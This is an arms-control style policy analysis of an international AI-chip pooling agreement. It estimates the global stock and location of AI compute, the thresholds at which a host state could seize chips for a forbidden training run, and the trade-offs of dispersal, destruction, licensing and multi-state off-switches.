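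A small share of governments carried out most of the seizures. Kennedy (1992), in *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries*, counted 598 acts of expropriation, across all industries, in 79 developing countries between 1960 and 1985. Of the more than 300 governments that held power in those countries, 28 carried out 374 of the acts. Many of the 28 had come to power through a coup or revolution and considered their predecessors' contracts illegitimate. A chip host that looks reliable when it signs an agreement could therefore become likely to seize the chips after a change of regime. Kennedy adds that the 28 governments encouraged or pressured others to expropriate, so excluding such governments as hosts might also prevent seizures by other states.

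Oil nationalizations are an imperfect precedent for chip seizures. Oil-producing governments took over foreign companies for long-term revenue, and they usually followed each other over months or years. Chip hosts would have to follow within days to matter in a short breakout. They might well move that fast, because waiting could leave them facing a rival with a far more capable AI system, whereas an oil producer could wait a year and still have its oil.

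If imitation is the main danger, the response to the first seizure matters most. After Iran's nationalisation, the British navy enforced an embargo, and American and British intelligence services helped overthrow the prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh. Few governments would want to repeat this, but judging by Kobrin's account, the nationalisation's visible failure seems to have deterred others for years. Punishment would help less against a common shock, because several hosts might seize compute before anyone had punished the first.

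Hosts may also be less tempted if they already get a good share of the benefits. Mahdavi reports that Iran received about 27% of the revenue from its oil in the years before nationalisation, while Saudi Arabia received 62%. Saudi Arabia negotiated an equal split of profits with its American operator in 1950 and did not begin to nationalise until 1974. Two countries are thin evidence, but an agreement could reasonably give chip hosts generous access to the pool's computing power for permitted uses.

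The parties could also agree in advance on what the other hosts must do after a seizure. If each had to switch off its own chips under inspection until the crisis ended, a government could protect itself from its neighbours without seizing anything. But every host would have to believe that the others had switched off their chips, just after one host had broken the agreement.

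## Today's distribution of chips put to the test

The world has far more AI chips than any pool in the examples so far, and most of them are in one country. To apply the counting rule, a planner needs to know how many chips are in each country. Ownership is a separate question, although it affects who could direct the chips' use.

### How many chips exist

The figure of 20.2 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten use seems to measure computing power rather than the number of devices. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25% of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. The figure dates from the end of 2025.

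The stock has probably more than doubled since then. Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that just over 60 very large sites had a capacity of about 12 million H100s in July, or 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. This implies a total of about 44 million, though some of those sites were still under construction. If the stock has grown as fast as quarterly sales, about 2.5-fold a year according to Epoch AI, it reached roughly 47 million by early December 2026.

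A round figure of 45 million is precise enough here because the likely range for most sales estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* spans a factor of about two. The count covers the five largest designers, includes delivered chips not yet installed, and doesn't subtract retired ones.

### Where the chips are and who owns them

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the latest split by location. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Applied to 45 million H100-equivalents, the shares come to:

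| Location | Share | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 32.4 million |
| China | 10% | 4.5 million |
| Everywhere else | 18% | 8.1 million |

The estimate relies on customs records. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) explains that these are useful because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. The American share is rising, and the United States accounted for 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many are weaker models. An agreement that capped the number of chips rather than their computing power would therefore be too harsh on China.

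Europe has a small share of the world's AI compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects about 2 gigawatts of AI data centres there by the end of 2026, mostly in the Nordic countries. At 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100-equivalents, that is enough for about 2 million H100-equivalents, or 4% of the world's stock. The true figure could be higher, since newer chips do more work per watt.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, about half of China's share by location. Smuggling probably explains most of the gap, because the ownership estimate leaves out smuggled chips, while the location estimate covers all compute in the country. In Koopmanschap and Barten's breakdown, Chinese owners hold 1.12 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents. Adding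 Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents brings China's share to nearly 9%.

Many companies that train leading models own few chips. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent most of their computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the cloud companies that own them, which also build data centres abroad. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) stresses that neither a firm's headquarters nor the location of its operations is enough to show that a government controls those operations.

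Location matters most in a seizure, but the American government could also claim legal authority over American firms' data centres abroad. Richardson and colleagues estimated that American authority, at home and abroad, could cover 76% of the world's compute, assuming that 54% was in the United States. With 72% there, the same calculation gives about 85%.

### One host is enough

A breakout needs 165,000 chips if the forbidden training run takes 10²⁶ FLOP and other states respond within a week. The United States has nearly 200 times that number, and China has 27 times that number. Each is therefore a decisive coalition by itself, so the coalition threshold, k, is one.

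Errors in the data are unlikely to change this conclusion. If the true stock of chips were half as large, China would still have 13 times what it needed. In theory, all the chips in the United States could finish the run in 51 minutes, and those in China in about six hours. Even if using so many chips at once wasted much of their computing capacity, other states would have no realistic chance of intervening in time. China could also run about 90 million copies of the model with 100 billion active parameters described earlier.

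Some smaller hosts are probably decisive too. If more than half of Europe's 2 million H100-equivalents are in the five Nordic countries, at least one of those countries has 200,000 or more. A single site can be enough, since Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1, a data centre built by Elon Musk's AI company, reached 200,000 H100-equivalents in February 2025. Epoch also estimates that the size of the largest site has since doubled about every seven months.

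If the parties pooled all 45 million chips and relied only on dispersal to keep them safe, they would need 273 fully independent hosts with just under 165,000 chips each, which is more hosts than there are countries.

### How much of the stock could stay

With two blocs, the pool has to stay below twice the breakout scale, wherever the chips are. For the one-week response, the limit is just under 330,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.7% of the current stock (1.6% of the stock at the end of 2025). Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's own AI chips in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Broadcom alone ships enough to reach the limit in about two weeks.

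The limit depends heavily on the forbidden project and the speed of the response:

| Forbidden run and response time | Breakout scale | Could the US break out alone today? | Could China? | Largest pool with two blocs | Share of 45 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP, 90 days | 12,900 | yes | yes | 26,000 | 0.06% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, 7 days | 165,000 | yes | yes | 330,000 | 0.7% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, 1 day | 1.16 million | yes | yes | 2.3 million | 5% |
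| 10²⁷ FLOP, 7 days | 1.65 million | yes | yes | 3.3 million | 7% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP, 1 day | 11.6 million | yes | no | 23 million | 51% |

The parties could keep most of today's chips without licences only in the last row's scenario, which assumes both a very demanding project and a response that governments have rarely managed. Even that limit would not stay safe for long. If algorithms improve sixfold in a year, it falls from 23 million to under 4 million.

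In the one-week case, the parties would have to deal with the other 44.7 million H100-equivalents. Leaving them outside the pool would not help, because a coalition could add them to the chips it seized.

Destroying the chips is the surest method and the most expensive. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, they would be worth $1.4 trillion, although newer models cost less per unit of computing power. The loss would fall mostly on a few companies. At the end of 2025, Google's holdings alone were 15 times the size of the permitted pool.

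A cheaper option is to switch off the surplus chips. The draft agreement provides for this where inspectors can't tell what chips are doing, and they would then keep checking that the chips stayed off. But a host that seized idle chips could switch them back on the same day. Disabled chips therefore still count towards breakout scale unless restoring them takes longer than the response time.

Inspectors could remove an essential part, such as the network equipment, and store it in a rival state. If the host needed two months to replace the parts and other states responded within a week, the chips would contribute nothing to a training run. But the host might have hidden spares, and a single chip can run small models without a fast network. This method suits an agreement whose members expect to need the chips again, but it is weaker than destroying them.

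The third option is to make the surplus chips work only with permission from several states. That could preserve most of their everyday value, and it would also change the test.

### Leaving, spreading or concentrating the chips

The main alternatives to spreading out the chips are to leave them where they are and monitor them, or to gather most of them at a few remote sites with a shared off-switch that a minority of member states, such as 30%, could trigger.

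This table compares them, using the full stock of 45 million chips, an agreement with 20 members and an off-switch that any six members can trigger. The third column ignores the practical difficulty of using so many chips at once.

| Arrangement | Most chips in one state | Time that state needs for 10²⁶ FLOP | Smallest group that could break out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left where they are | 32.4 million | 51 minutes | 1 |
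| Spread equally over 50 states | 900,000 | 31 hours | 1 |
| At five remote sites in five states | 9 million | 3 hours | 1 |
| Any of these, with a working off-switch | unchanged | cannot finish if others object in time | 15 |

The switch provides nearly all the protection, and it would work the same way wherever the chips were. Without it, concentration is dangerous, because even the most remote site is on some state's territory. At today's scale, spreading the chips over 50 states also fails, though it would give others a day or so to act instead of an hour.

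Monitoring chips in place is the easiest option to adopt because companies would keep their buildings and customers, and nobody would have to ship millions of chips. Some of the tools may be introduced for other reasons. American policymakers are increasingly interested in technical methods of checking where chips are to catch smugglers, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). Such checks could reveal that someone had moved a chip out of a declared data centre, but they would do little about a government that seized the data centre and left the chips in their racks.

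Concentrating the chips would make inspection simpler, and if the sites are far from towns, other states could threaten to bomb them without endangering many civilians. This would be a reasonable last resort against a weak host, but much less reasonable against a nuclear power. A project that began with the largest existing sites would also begin mostly in the United States. According to Liang, China has only three of the top 60.

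### The power to stop and the power to use

An off-switch gives a minority a different kind of power from the one a coalition of hosts gets by seizing chips. If any six of 20 members can stop the chips, a coalition can keep them running only if fewer than six members remain outside it. It therefore needs at least 15 members. In general, with n members and s needed to stop, the number needed to use the chips against the others' wishes is

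n − s + 1

Lowering the number of members needed to stop the chips therefore raises the number needed to misuse them. A licence that needs 15 of 20 signatures has the same effect, because any six members can block it by refusing to sign.

The six members who stop the chips don't gain any computing power. If they act on a false alarm, everyone loses some days of service, but the parties can switch the chips back on. A breakout may be irreversible. This difference justifies requiring a much smaller group to stop the chips than to use them.

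States could abuse the power to stop sites, just as they could the power to refuse licences. If six allies could choose which sites to stop, they might switch off only their rivals' chips. A rule that stops every site at once would deprive the allies of compute too, although states that used little AI would hardly notice.

With a working switch, even two blocs can safely share a pool of any size. Suppose the 20 members are split 12 to eight. Each bloc has the six members needed to stop the chips, but neither has the 15 needed to use them alone. If the split were 15 to five, the smaller bloc could not stop the larger from using the chips.

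A percentage threshold also lets a bloc change the balance by adding friendly states. If the bloc of 12 brought in ten more states, the agreement would have 30 members and the 30% threshold would rise to nine, one more than the other bloc's eight members. It would be safer to give each bloc its own right to stop the chips, whatever the total membership.

All of this assumes that the switch works when the host's soldiers control the building. A switch that waits for a stop command is weak, because the host can cut the cable or jam the signal. Chips that stop unless they keep receiving permission, as with the licences described earlier, are better, because cutting the cable stops them too. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals found some form of off-switch in four and offline licensing in three. Suitable hardware is not yet ready for today's chips, so the first row of the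 table above describes the current situation.

Of the new arrangements, concentration would do the most harm if the switch failed, because the host of a remote site could have 9 million chips. Spreading the chips works best as a backup, which requires a small pool.

### More states with chips and skills

Spreading would give chips to states that have few today, and their technicians would learn to run large data centres. Suppose 14 hosts, seven in each bloc, shared a pool of just under 330,000 chips. Each would have about 23,500 and could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 49 days if nobody stopped it. After a year of sixfold progress, the same run would take eight days. Koopmanschap and Barten note that enforcement becomes more expensive as more actors become able to violate an agreement.

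Part of the reply is that chips are spreading anyway. Europe 2031 projects that European capacity will grow from 2 gigawatts to almost 21 by 2031. But an agreement strict enough to disable 99% of the world's chips would presumably stop that growth, so the growth could not excuse creating new hosts under the agreement.

A better reply is to choose hosts that already have large data centres and skilled staff, since they would gain little from joining and most would end up with fewer chips than before. But this rules out many of the neutral countries that would otherwise make good hosts, so the planner has to weigh the value of another independent host against the risk of training another potential violator.

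### More sites to guard and attack

Every additional site needs guards and inspectors, and chips must be transported to it. Koopmanschap and Barten note that diverting chips in transit becomes easier as a violation requires fewer of them. Losing a lorry carrying 500 chips hardly matters when a breakout takes 165,000, but it would matter a great deal if 2,000 were enough.

Fourteen sites, though, is very few compared with today, when the 60-odd giant data centres hold only 27% of the world's AI compute. It is fairer to compare 14 sites with two, one in each bloc, which would pass the two-bloc test just as well. The other 12 are worth guarding only if they bring some other benefit, such as protection if a bloc splits or a war destroys some of the chips.

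The Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's data centres showed that war is a real possibility. Epoch AI judged in April that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the growth of AI computing, though it could slow data centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. The same war could also drive out the inspectors of a pool with chips in the Gulf.

An attack that destroys chips doesn't make a breakout easier, but moving chips out of danger might. If a threatened host sent its 23,500 chips to an ally for safekeeping, the ally's holding would double. An agreement should therefore require hosts to disable endangered chips where they are.

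The vulnerability of data centres also has an advantage, because if fairly cheap drones can damage them, a middling power could stop a neighbour from seizing one, and might respond more quickly. An agreement has to leave the sites exposed enough for that threat to work, yet protect them against thieves and ordinary enemies, which will be hard to arrange in a region already at war.

### Giving up a lead

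The largest holders of AI compute have the strongest reason to refuse. The United States now has about seven times as much as China. Under the two-bloc limit, each side would keep fewer than 165,000 H100-equivalents. China would give up about 96% of its chips, while the American side would give up more than 99% and accept parity with China.

Many Americans want to go in the opposite direction. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) presents AI infrastructure as a source of global power and describes a narrow window for democracies to pull ahead. For a government that shares this view, losing the lead is the main drawback of the agreement.

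A ban on frontier training removes some of the lead's military value, but chips can still run existing models for companies, scientists and armies. A stronger reason for the United States to give up its lead is that it gives no protection if the danger comes from the AI system itself. An American government that accepted this argument might give up its lead to stop everyone else from building such a system, but one that saw China as the main danger probably would not.

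The order of the cuts would cause trouble even if both governments accepted the goal. If each repeatedly halved its stock, China would fall below breakout scale after five rounds and the United States after eight. In between, only the United States could break out alone. Soviet diplomats objected to a similar imbalance in the American atomic plan of 1946.

The United States could instead cut to China's level first, destroying or disabling about 28 million H100-equivalents before China gave up any. Congress seems very unlikely to agree to that. Licences would avoid some of the difficulty, because both countries could convert their chips at the same time and keep using them. Neither would have to accept a period in which only the other could break out.
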